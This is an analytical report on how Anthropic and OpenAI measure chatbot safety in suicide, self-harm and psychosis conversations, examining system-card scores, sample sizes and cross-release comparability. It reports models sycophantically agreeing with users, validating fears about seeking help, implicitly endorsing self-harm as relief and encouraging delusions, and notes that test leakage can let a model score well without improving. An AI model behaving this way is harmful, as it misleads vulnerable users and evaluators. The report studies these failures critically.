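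The margins are wide because the tests are small. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, Anthropic tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on about 50 conversations each, and the other models on about 90 to 100. The Opus and Sonnet models probably have about twice as many because Anthropic combined their results with and without extended reasoning, while the Fable 5.1 results include only conversations with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the score from 60% to 70%, Anthropic would need about 350 conversations per model. A moderate improvement or decline in 2026 could therefore have gone unnoticed.

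The system prompt makes a much bigger difference than the choice of model. It raised the score by 21 points for Opus 5, 34 for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Fable 5, whose failures fell from 42% of conversations to 4%. People who use claude.ai may therefore be getting better responses even though the underlying models have not clearly improved. Anthropic can also change a system prompt quickly. According to the July card, it added instructions before launch that meaningfully reduced problems its reviewers had found in Opus 5. Other companies that build on Claude have to write comparable instructions themselves, which Anthropic encourages.

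Scores on the single-message test are still too close to 100% to show much improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that models without a system prompt responded safely to between 98.80% and 99.67% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 both scored 100%. On the related topic of disordered eating, safe responses to risky messages without the system prompt fell from 97.88% for Fable 5 to 95.69% for Fable 5.1. Failures roughly doubled, and the margins of error can't explain the drop, but Anthropic still called the two models comparable. With the system prompt, the gap almost disappeared.

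Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after the last scores in the table.

### What Anthropic's reviewers noticed

Two models with the same score can fail in different ways, and comments from Anthropic's policy experts show some of these differences. They found Opus 5 less likely than Opus 4.8 to tell users in distress that it would always be available. This matters for emotional reliance, because a user who believes Claude will always be there has less reason to look for other help. The experts also found Opus 5 better at working from the user's own account instead of guessing at their feelings or motives.

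Its replies were often too long and roundabout, though, which could overwhelm someone who is struggling. It speculated more about which mental health condition a user might have. It sometimes gave too much detail or suggested clinically contested alternatives to self-harm. It also sometimes validated people's fears about getting help while trying to persuade them to seek it.

Fable 5.1 improved on some of these problems. It suggested the contested alternatives less often than Mythos 5 did and was more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It also distinguished suicidal thoughts from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. But the reviewers found that the model sometimes implicitly endorsed self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. It also validated fears about seeking help and mildly amplified users' bad experiences with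 crisis services. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed users to human support, but Anthropic still considered them undesirable.

The reviewers work for Anthropic, and they described patterns without counting how often each occurred. Still, their comments are more informative about what changed between models than the scores are. The reviewers noted both gains and losses, which is consistent with the flat scores.

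### Sycophancy when people ask for advice

Sycophancy improved more clearly than the suicide and self-harm scores in 2026, and Anthropic studied it in live conversations as well as in tests.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April. Researchers kept about 639,000 from separate users and used an automatic classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether Claude had been willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoken frankly.

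Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality, so they produced the most sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,100 in the sample. In these, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not.

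Anthropic then used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations and trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on them. In a prefilled test, Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. The rate also fell in other areas of advice, which suggests that what the models learned applies beyond relationships. Anthropic cautioned that it changes many things between models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

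The 25% sycophancy rate comes from ordinary conversations, but the halving comes from a stress test that Anthropic built from conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The study did not repeat the live measurement with Opus 4.7, so the result does not show that live sycophancy fell from 25% to about 12%.

The broader audit results improved too, though not with every release. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit. Fable 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 overall but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best audit scores of any model so far, across thousands of simulated scenarios. By then the audit covered much more than sycophancy, including whether a model takes actions that are hard to reverse, so its overall score is weak evidence of how a model responds to people in distress.

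### How sycophancy bears on crises

A fall in sycophancy is most relevant to psychosis and mania. People in these states may want the chatbot to agree with a false belief or a grandiose plan, and agreeing is then itself the crisis failure. The audit tests for this quite directly by measuring how much models encourage delusions, and the 4.5 models' 70% to 85% reduction on that measure is probably Anthropic's best evidence of progress on psychosis. The company has no equivalent of OpenAI's pass rates for psychosis and mania. The mental health sections of its cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 don't cover them, only suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

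The connection with suicide is weaker but real. A suicidal user may push back by insisting that nobody can help, rejecting each suggestion and describing a crisis line that let them down. In the guidance study, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. A model that holds its position better under pressure might also be less likely to agree that seeking help is pointless. But Anthropic measured the improvement on personal advice, such as whether a partner was at fault, and the same model could behave differently with a user in danger.

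Many crisis failures also have nothing to do with sycophancy, so reducing it would not fix them. A model can miss an indirect sign of suicidal intent, bury a crisis number in a very long reply, give too much detail or fail to suggest human help.

Reducing sycophancy could make some conversations worse. A model can score well on sycophancy by disagreeing bluntly, and a person who is frightened or ashamed may stop talking to a chatbot that contradicts them. Anthropic had already found in testing that Haiku 4.5's pushback could come across as excessive. In conversations about suicide, Anthropic says it wants its models to acknowledge what a person believes without reinforcing it. This requires both warmth and disagreement, but a sycophancy score mainly measures disagreement.

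When Anthropic released Opus 5, it had the best overall audit result of any Claude model, but its score in long conversations about suicide and self-harm was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 4.8's. The faults reviewers found in those conversations included somewhat sycophantic validation of users' fears about asking for help.

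## Why critics doubt that company figures show a trend

Critics disagree about how much of the published scores to reject. Some think nobody should rely on a company's account of its own safety without outside checks. Others accept comparisons within a single system card but not trends inferred from one card to the next. Most of the critics wrote about OpenAI.

### The case against taking a company's word

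Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and led its product safety team in 2021, argued in a New York Times essay that the public should not simply believe the company. The essay ran on 28 October 2025, the day after OpenAI published its main figures. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler wrote that Altman had offered little evidence, according to *Moral hazard*, DT Next's edited reprint of the essay.

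Adler's distrust came partly from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in spring 2025. OpenAI had reported no problem because, as it later admitted, it had not tested for sycophancy. Adler estimated that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

He called the new statistics a small step. OpenAI had estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, but "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Deepfake Watch quoted him. He asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other kinds of safety data.

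OpenAI did publish one comparison over time, the 65% to 80% fall in the rate of bad responses. That figure describes how ChatGPT replies, while Adler wanted to know whether more or fewer users were in crisis. The number of bad responses depends on both. The lack of earlier figures on users in crisis probably matters little for the October update, because crisis conversations would have had to nearly triple in seven weeks to cancel out a 65% fall in the failure rate. It matters much more over a year or more, as the number of users and the ways they use ChatGPT change.

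Adler also gave a reason to doubt any company's figures, writing on his Substack that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, quoted the remark in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and noted that the subtitle of OpenAI's post announced the company's success. A company could run ten tests and publish only the six that went well without printing anything untrue.

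Three former US consumer protection officials raised similar doubts in a brief that Georgetown Law (2025) published on 3 November. Stephanie Nguyen and Samuel Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and Erie Meyer, formerly of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, objected that OpenAI had not explained why it measured psychosis and self-harm but not, for example, substance abuse. They also objected that it had not described in detail how it found problematic conversations or promised to update its figures regularly. They asked for consistent criteria and "longitudinal measures", which track the same quantity over time, so that the public could judge whether harms were declining. They also wanted independent audits that government agencies would run or could at least review.

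The former officials also asked how independent the clinicians were and whether their advice would prevail when it conflicted with revenue. They suspected that OpenAI had brought the clinicians in only to judge finished models. OpenAI's post lists writing ideal responses among the clinicians' tasks, which partly answers that suspicion, but the post does not address what happens when clinical advice would cost the company money.

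Mental health professionals interviewed by The New York Times thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's summary of the newspaper's investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Altman had written that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. The clinicians said that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation, and that they might make up 5% to 15% of the population. OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% covers only users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Both figures could be right, but OpenAI's leaves out a much larger group of people whom a chatbot might be pushing towards a crisis.

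The Raine family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI shortened safety testing and weakened its self-harm safeguards to keep users engaged, as Platformer reported in October 2025. If a court accepted these allegations, the company's reports on its own tests would be harder to trust.

Some critics concluded that better reporting would not be enough. Adler thought laws might be necessary because companies cut corners when they compete. In *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology cited his essay as evidence that voluntary promises do not work.

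These critics complain that outsiders would have no way of knowing if a published figure were wrong, though none of them identified one that was.

### How little outsiders can check

The main evidence in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 was the company's Production Benchmarks. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, found "vanishingly little detail" about what they test beyond category names such as "mental health" and "emotional reliance". He later found one-sentence definitions of those two categories in the October addendum, which he had missed.

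The Production Benchmarks table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores to three decimal places but no sample sizes, though readers can estimate some of them. The extremism scores take only four values, 0.925, 0.962, 0.981 and 1.000, which match 49, 51, 52 and 53 correct answers out of 53, so the test probably had 53 conversations or a multiple of that. The self-harm scores include both 0.961 and 0.962, and a test would normally need more than 500 conversations to produce two values that close together. A five-point change would be hard to explain by chance on the self-harm test but could easily be noise on a 53-conversation test.

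Sample size is one of the easier things to infer. Readers cannot tell from the scores what the conversations were like, how OpenAI worded its policy for the grader, or whether a typical failure was a clumsy sentence or a dangerous one.

### Comparisons within a table and between tables

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, is less suspicious of the numbers. In his review of the GPT-5.6 card, he praised the difficulty of OpenAI's hard prompts and accepted its estimate that the new model would break policy in ordinary use about as often as GPT-5.5 or slightly less. But he often could not tell whether a score was good, because each company runs its detailed tests mainly on its own models and changes in method had made many of the measurements "incompatible with past system cards."

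OpenAI largely agrees, and warned in October 2025 that its future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, though it still called them an important way to track progress. By July 2026 it was warning more firmly that readers should generally not compare scores in a card's table with scores from elsewhere, because policies, graders and datasets change. It repeated this in the August card. To make comparison possible, it reruns older models on the current tests and prints their new scores beside the latest model's.

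Even within one table, the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. In the July card's simulated mental health conversations, 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 82.0% of GPT-5.5's, so noncompliant replies fell by 95%. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older model, scored 98.5%. Compared with that model, noncompliant replies fell by only 40%, from 1.5% to 0.9%, and without a sample size it is hard to rule out chance.

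A company's claim that a model improves on its predecessor is weak evidence of a long-term trend. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, but the comparison included no earlier model. It also covered challenging requests in general, not crises in particular. If every release came with a similar claim based on its own tests, all the claims could be true even without steady progress.

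Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that the scores measure the right thing. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), he objected that OpenAI's mental health tests only check whether the model violated a policy, when he cares most about whether the reply helped the user. In his later review, he argued that the best rate of violations is not zero, because helping someone in a dangerous situation can mean going beyond what a cautious company would allow. He pointed out that GPT-5.5 had scored much worse on mental health, yet he could not recall any complaints that it handled such conversations unusually badly. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to complain. But if the drop had no effect on users, a rise in the same score might not help them either.

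He proposed that all major AI companies run one another's tests. This would show whether a score of 0.95 is good by industry standards and would make it harder for a company to design a test that suits its own models. A reader of his newsletter agreed but warned that the more organizations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into training data. A model trained on the test could then score well without having improved. Companies could reduce this risk by letting one trusted organization keep the test private, but outsiders would then have to rely on that organization without seeing the questions.

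### How the developers answer

The developers' best answer to the charge of selective publishing is that they publish bad results too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported score drops in their system cards, including drops on self-harm. OpenAI also shared interim results from tests that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, some of them worse than earlier models' results. It wrote that it was doing so "for purposes of transparency".

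This is good evidence against the crudest version of Adler's complaint. However, readers know only about drops on the tests that companies chose to publish, and the companies often explain those drops in little detail. When OpenAI reported a drop on a self-harm test in August 2026, it said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during live trials, but it did not publish the rates or the size of the trials.

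OpenAI says it changed its tests because its models were scoring too close to the maximum on the old ones to show further improvement. In its October 2025 post, it also argued that difficult cases help it measure progress more precisely, because crisis conversations are rare in ordinary use.

Saturation is a good reason to introduce new tests, but it does not force a company to give up long comparisons. When statistical agencies update the basket of goods behind a price index, they calculate the old and new versions side by side for a period so that they can join the two series. OpenAI does something similar when it runs older models on new tests. But the comparison models in its July table go back only to GPT-5.1 Thinking, so the table does not show how the newest models compare with GPT-4o. Keeping one or two old models in every table would be an easy improvement for as long as OpenAI can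 still run them.

Privacy is a further constraint, because crisis conversations are among the most sensitive that a company holds and publishing them could expose the people who wrote them. In the July card, however, OpenAI cited its privacy policy for a narrower purpose, to explain why it analyzed only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Users who refuse may differ from those who agree, and some may refuse because they discuss their mental health. Privacy therefore limits what OpenAI can measure and is a good reason not to release transcripts, but it does not justify withholding failure rates or sample sizes, which reveal nothing about any one user.

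OpenAI did publish some rates in that card, and they are closer to what Adler had requested than its earlier figures were. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to look for policy violations. It forecast that responses breaking its mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies. Both figures are absolute rates, based on roughly representative traffic. However, the drop passed only a lenient test of statistical significance, and OpenAI did not correct for having tested many categories at once, so the drop could be due to chance.

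The forecast also does not extend the earlier record, because OpenAI had changed its method since the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI wrote that its new figures for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the forecasts in that card, so it could not fairly check whether those forecasts had come true. The company promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

### Five points of disagreement

The sides agree on more than the harsher criticism suggests. OpenAI warns readers not to line up scores from different cards, and Mowshowitz accepts many of its comparisons within one card. They still differ on five questions:

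1. Can scores from different releases be compared? OpenAI relies on running older models again on its current tests. The former officials at Georgetown want the same measures repeated over time.

2. Does the choice of test cases favor the new model? Mowshowitz observed, about a test built from replies that users had flagged for factual errors, that starting from old failures should give any new model a small edge.

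3. Who should decide that a response has failed? Critics ask whether following the developer's policy actually helps the user.

4. Do better test scores mean fewer failures in real conversations? OpenAI treats its offline tests and live measurements as complementary, but the two sometimes disagree.

5. Do outsiders find the same improvement? The former officials want independent audits and Mowshowitz wants companies to test one another's models, because neither thinks a developer's own results are enough.

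## Whether scores from different releases can be compared

OpenAI's self-harm scores can't be reliably compared across system cards, because the same model often scores quite differently from one card to the next. For the models behind ChatGPT's everyday replies, the cards report fixed-test scores of 0.938 for GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, 0.895 for GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant in May and 0.934 for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The apparent decline until May and recovery by August may therefore not reflect real changes in the models.

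OpenAI warned in July 2026 that scores from outside a card's own table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the newest results, and the older cards show how much this matters.

### The same model in different cards

The clearest example is a pair of GPT-5 snapshots, which are dated versions that should not change. In its October 2025 card, OpenAI tested them on conversations in which users express an intent to harm themselves. The 15 August version scored 0.874 and the 3 October version scored 0.933. In the GPT-5.1 card, published sixteen days after the first card, OpenAI gave both versions 0.893. The newer snapshot failed 47% less often than the older one in the first card, but equally often in the second.

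Other differences between the two snapshots persisted. On requests for self-harm instructions, both snapshots scored 5.3 points higher in November than in October, so the newer one kept its lead of 8.5 points. On emotional reliance, the August snapshot's score rose from 0.507 to 0.688, so its failure rate fell from 49% to 31% although the model was the same. But in both cards, the October snapshot failed about 95% less often than the August one. The gains OpenAI claimed in October on emotional reliance, and on psychosis and mania, therefore remained after the test changed, while the gain on self-harm intent disappeared.

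The scores continued to change after that. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Instant a self-harm score of 0.925 in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2. The same model scored 0.874 in the March card for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.836 in *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May. Its reported failure rate more than doubled in five months, from 7.5% to 16.4%.

The table below adds the August card. The fixed test grades one final reply per conversation, while the dynamic test grades every reply to a simulated user. Each column comes from a single card, so figures can be fairly compared only within a column.

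| Model | Fixed, Dec | Fixed, Mar | Fixed, May | Fixed, Aug | Dynamic, Mar | Dynamic, May | Dynamic, Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.836 | – | 0.845 | 0.842 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.936 | – | 0.920 | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 0.878 | 0.844 | – | 0.913 | 0.839 |
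| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | – | 0.875 | – | – | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | – | 0.937 | – | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | 0.934 | – | – | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | – | 0.932 | – | – | 0.911 |

Each row shows the same model's scores on what looks like the same test. In most rows the scores drift down, though GPT-5.2 Instant ended almost where it began on the fixed test and gained more than five points on the dynamic one.

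### Why the scores move

OpenAI's usual explanation is that the comparison values come from the latest versions of its older models. It updates models without renaming them, so "GPT-5.1 Instant" may have been a different model in May than in December. These updates can be large. The August card lists two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant separately, and the June update failed the fixed self-harm test 60% less often than the original. The name GPT-5.6 Sol also covers two models, a July version for coding and work tools and an August version for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among its recent cards, so those models' scores may shift too.

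Model updates cannot explain all of the score changes. The August card lists GPT-5.5 Instant separately from its May and June updates, so the plain "GPT-5.5 Instant" column is presumably the version that OpenAI launched. That version scored 3.4 points lower on the fixed test than it had in May, and 7.4 points lower on the dynamic test. GPT-5.3 Instant's scores fell by 3.8 and 10.8 points over the same period. Since both models' scores fell, the more likely explanation is that the tests became harder or the grading stricter.

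OpenAI's tests with prompts that combine text and a picture offer stronger evidence that a test changed. Between May and August, GPT-5.3 Instant's self-harm score on these tests fell from 0.993 to 0.871, and GPT-5.5 Instant's fell from 0.982 to 0.868. The same two models' scores for images involving hate, extremism and erotica moved by less than 0.02. OpenAI probably changed the self-harm image test, since an update is unlikely to have worsened only the responses to self-harm images, in both models at once and by almost the same amount.

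OpenAI had apparently changed its grading before, and that time scores rose. In December 2025, its staff read the replies that had failed its self-harm image test, found that the grader had wrongly failed some acceptable ones, and promised to fix it. By the following spring, all four models from that table had better scores, with GPT-5.1 Thinking rising from 0.936 to 0.984. In November, OpenAI had called that model's 0.936 a drop and said it was working on improvements, but the grader's mistakes may have caused some of the drop.

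A policy change can also move the scores, because the grader checks replies against the current policy. While GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI published a post about recognizing context in sensitive conversations that described updating its policies and training for suicide and self-harm with help from mental health experts. If the August tests used the updated policy, older models would have lost points for breaking rules that OpenAI had not yet written when it trained them, and the June update would have gained points by learning those rules. The August scores largely fit this pattern. OpenAI has not confirmed the connection, but if it is right, part of the June update's jump shows how well the model learned a new standard, which would be progress only to the extent that the new standard is better for users.

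Scores also vary by chance because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, and a model grader can judge the same reply differently. On a test of 500 conversations, chance alone can easily make two scores near 0.9 differ by three points. This could explain small changes, such as GPT-5.3 Instant's fall from 0.895 to 0.884 between March and May, but not GPT-5.1 Instant's total fall of almost nine points.

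### How the tests themselves changed

Besides these unannounced shifts, OpenAI openly reorganized its tests several times in a year:

| Card | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Adds fixed tests for mental health and emotional reliance |
| December 2025 | Merges the two self-harm tests, on intent and on instructions, into one |
| March 2026 | Adds dynamic tests; leaves mental health and emotional reliance out of the fixed table |
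| August 2026 | Adds tests for users under 18 |
| September 2026 | Renames the metric "safe completion rate" and adds tests of hidden risk |

Before all this, OpenAI had already replaced its saturated "standard" evaluations with the Production Benchmarks.

The December merger of the intent and instructions scores cannot have been the only change. If it were, each merged score would be an average of the two November scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning version, scored 0.958 for intent and 0.950 for instructions in November. An average of these cannot be below 0.950, but its merged score was 0.937. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the merger alone could explain the merged score of 0.925, which lies between its November scores of 0.909 for intent and 0.950 for instructions.

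The March change matters more for anyone following psychosis and mania. OpenAI's "mental health" test, which covers these, had shown one of the largest gains of October 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.995 on it, which left almost no room to measure further progress. OpenAI then moved the category to the dynamic test, where the same model scored 1.000, the maximum, in the first card to report it. The public series of fixed-test scores for psychosis and mania lasted less than two months.

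The tests for teenagers show how much a score depends on the choice of conversations. In the August card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.958 on self-harm in the under-18 tests and 0.844 in the general ones, even though OpenAI applies stricter rules to users under 18 in some areas, which might be expected to lower scores. The general test probably contains harder conversations, since the model is unlikely to treat suicidal teenagers better than suicidal adults.

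In September 2026, OpenAI added test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the model can recognize the danger only from the exchange as a whole. It reported significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on all of them. These conversations address a weakness of the older tests, but they start another new series of scores that can't be compared with the earlier ones.

Some of OpenAI's figures do not appear in its system cards. According to NeuronFeed, the company's internal tests of its work on context showed a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a 39% improvement where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses increased by half, as in a rise from 40% to 60%, or that failures fell by half, as in a rise in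 safe responses from 90% to 95%. Neither of the reported improvements can be matched to a column in the table above.

### Old scores in a new table

OpenAI prints older models' scores beside a new model's. The comparison is fair only if all the models have been given the same test, and in July 2026 they apparently had not been.

The table shows self-harm scores from two system cards for the Thinking models and their successors. The first is OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), and the second is the July card for GPT-5.6.

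| Model | Fixed, April | Fixed, July | Dynamic, April | Dynamic, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.945 | – | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.962 | – | 0.947 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.954 | – | 0.905 |

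Each of the three oldest models has the same scores in both cards, to three decimal places, in every category the cards share. That is 33 scores in all across the fixed and dynamic tests. Scores vary too much when OpenAI reruns a model for this to be luck, so OpenAI must have copied the older models' results from April.

The hate category supports this. By July, OpenAI had merged its tests for hate and harassment. The three older models had done much worse on harassment than on hate in April, so their merged scores should have been lower than their earlier hate scores. Instead, the scores were identical.

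GPT-5.5 is the exception: OpenAI evidently tested it again, and its scores fell sharply. On the dynamic mental health test, its score went from 0.981 in April to 0.820 in July, so the share of its replies that broke the policy rose from 1.9% to 18%. Either an update made GPT-5.5 much worse, or OpenAI made the test harder, or it ran the model with different settings, such as less time to reason.

Whatever caused the difference between GPT-5.5's April and July scores, GPT-5.6 Sol's 95% fall in noncompliant replies on that test in the July card shrinks to about 53% if the April score is the baseline. Mowshowitz was puzzled that GPT-5.5's low score had brought no complaints, but a change in the test may explain that score. If the test did become harder, the copied scores also overstate how well GPT-5.4 Thinking and the older models would do on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol may compare better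 with them than the table suggests.

In the July results, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.856 on the dynamic self-harm test, the lowest of any model in the table. About one in seven of its replies broke the policy. OpenAI did not discuss the score alongside the table. The smaller, cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.947 on the same test, so the most capable model in the family was not the safest by this measure.

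### When a drop counts as a drop

OpenAI often describes a lower score as "comparable" to the previous model's or says the decline is not statistically significant. According to the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test for the fixed tests.

The test is paired because both models answer the same conversations. Most of these say nothing about which model is better, since both models pass or both fail. The McNemar test ignores them and looks only at the conversations on which the models disagree. Let *b* be the number that only the old model passed and *c* the number that only the new model passed. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so *b* and *c* should be roughly equal. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the real one if the tosses were fair. With *n* = *b* + *c* disagreements, of which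 the larger group has *m*,

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, *m*) + C(*n*, *m* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2^*n*

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways of choosing *m* items from *n*. Researchers usually call a difference significant when *p* is below 0.05.

The extremism test in the May card is small. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943, which is consistent with 53 and 50 passes out of 53. The models therefore disagreed on three conversations, and the new model failed all three. If the two models were equally likely to fail, the chance of all three disagreements going the same way would be 2 / 2³, or 0.25, so the drop of almost six points was not significant. With five disagreements in the same direction, *p* would be 0.0625, and with six it would be 0.031. A model therefore can't do significantly worse than another on this test, at the 0.05 level, unless it fails at least six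 conversations that the other passes.

GPT-5.5 Instant's self-harm score fell by much less, from 0.884 to 0.878. On a test of about 500 conversations, that is a net loss of three, too few to be statistically significant. OpenAI marked only two drops in that table as significant, those on gore and sexual content. Its conclusion that GPT-5.5 Instant was comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on self-harm was fair.

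But OpenAI compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, which can hide a slow decline. In March, it acknowledged that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm, on both the fixed and dynamic tests. In May, it compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant and found no significant change. GPT-5.2 Instant, in the same table, had scored 0.936, a failure rate of 6.4%. GPT-5.5 Instant failed 12.2% of the time, almost twice as often. On a test of 500 conversations, that gap would be significant regardless of how many conversations both models failed, but it isn't flagged by the card's asterisks, which mark only significant changes from the previous model.

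In April, OpenAI was vaguer, writing that GPT-5.5 was on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking and that the drops were not significant for "most categories", without naming the exceptions. Self-harm was probably one of them. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.987 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.959. If all four models in that row answered the same conversations, and each conversation got one verdict, the smallest test that could produce their rounded scores has 458 conversations. On a test of that size, GPT-5.4 Thinking would have failed 6 and GPT-5.5 19. The case most favorable to GPT-5.5 is that the two models failed entirely different conversations, which gives 25 disagreements split 19 to 6 and a *p*-value of about 0.015. Any overlap in failures, or a larger test, would make the drop harder to attribute to chance.

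The dynamic test is harder to analyze this way. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so two models never have the same conversation beyond the first message. Replies within a conversation are not independent either. A model that starts to go along with a user's despair will often continue in its next reply, so forty bad replies might come from only four conversations. This may be why OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant's drop in score on emotional reliance in May was not statistically significant, even though the share of bad replies rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

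In August, OpenAI reported one significant drop on the dynamic self-harm test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the share of noncompliant replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The two models scored almost the same on the fixed test.

### Whether the newer models do better

Despite these problems, linking the cards through models that appear in more than one of them can give some indication of the direction of change. Statistical agencies join price indexes in a similar way.

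In the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant failed 11.6% of the fixed self-harm test and GPT-5.1 Instant failed 16.4%, a ratio of 0.71. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 6.6% and GPT-5.3 Instant failed 15.4%, a ratio of 0.43. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.30, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol fails about 70% less often than GPT-5.1 Instant. The comparison could also go through the March card, or through GPT-5.5 Instant instead of GPT-5.3 Instant. The ranges below come from all three routes.

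| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) compared with | Fixed self-harm test | Dynamic self-harm test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant (November 2025) | 64% to 70% fewer failures | 66% to 74% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant (December 2025) | 19% to 42% fewer | Between 40% fewer and 123% more |

The method assumes that a harder test multiplies every model's failure rate by about the same factor, which is only roughly true. The ranges also leave out the ordinary margin of error. Still, the first row is consistent enough to believe. GPT-5.1 Instant was about as good on self-harm as the October 2025 version of GPT-5, narrowly beating it on both of November's tests. So on OpenAI's own difficult cases, ChatGPT's default model probably failed on self-harm less than half as often in August 2026 as in autumn 2025.

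The second row is much less encouraging. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.1 Instant came just a month later with GPT-5.2 Instant, and the dynamic results do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better or worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. In between, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant did worse, and the June update reversed the decline. ChatGPT users would have had a model that handled these conversations better in January 2026 than in May.

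The Thinking models followed a similar path. GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on self-harm, according to AI Productivity's summary of its system card, and in April it had the best score of any model in the table. GPT-5.5 then scored lower. If the copied scores can be trusted, GPT-5.6 Sol's July score on the fixed test was between those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

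In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across the fixed safety tests and improved on it in all three dynamic tests, including self-harm. But results on the dynamic self-harm test had just worsened with GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra may have surpassed the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant or may only have recovered part of the loss. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models released later that month, did not differ significantly from their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the dynamic tests.

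Scores have therefore risen by large amounts and fallen by smaller ones. A new model number is a poor guide to whether they will rise or fall next, because the largest recent gain came with an update that kept the same number.

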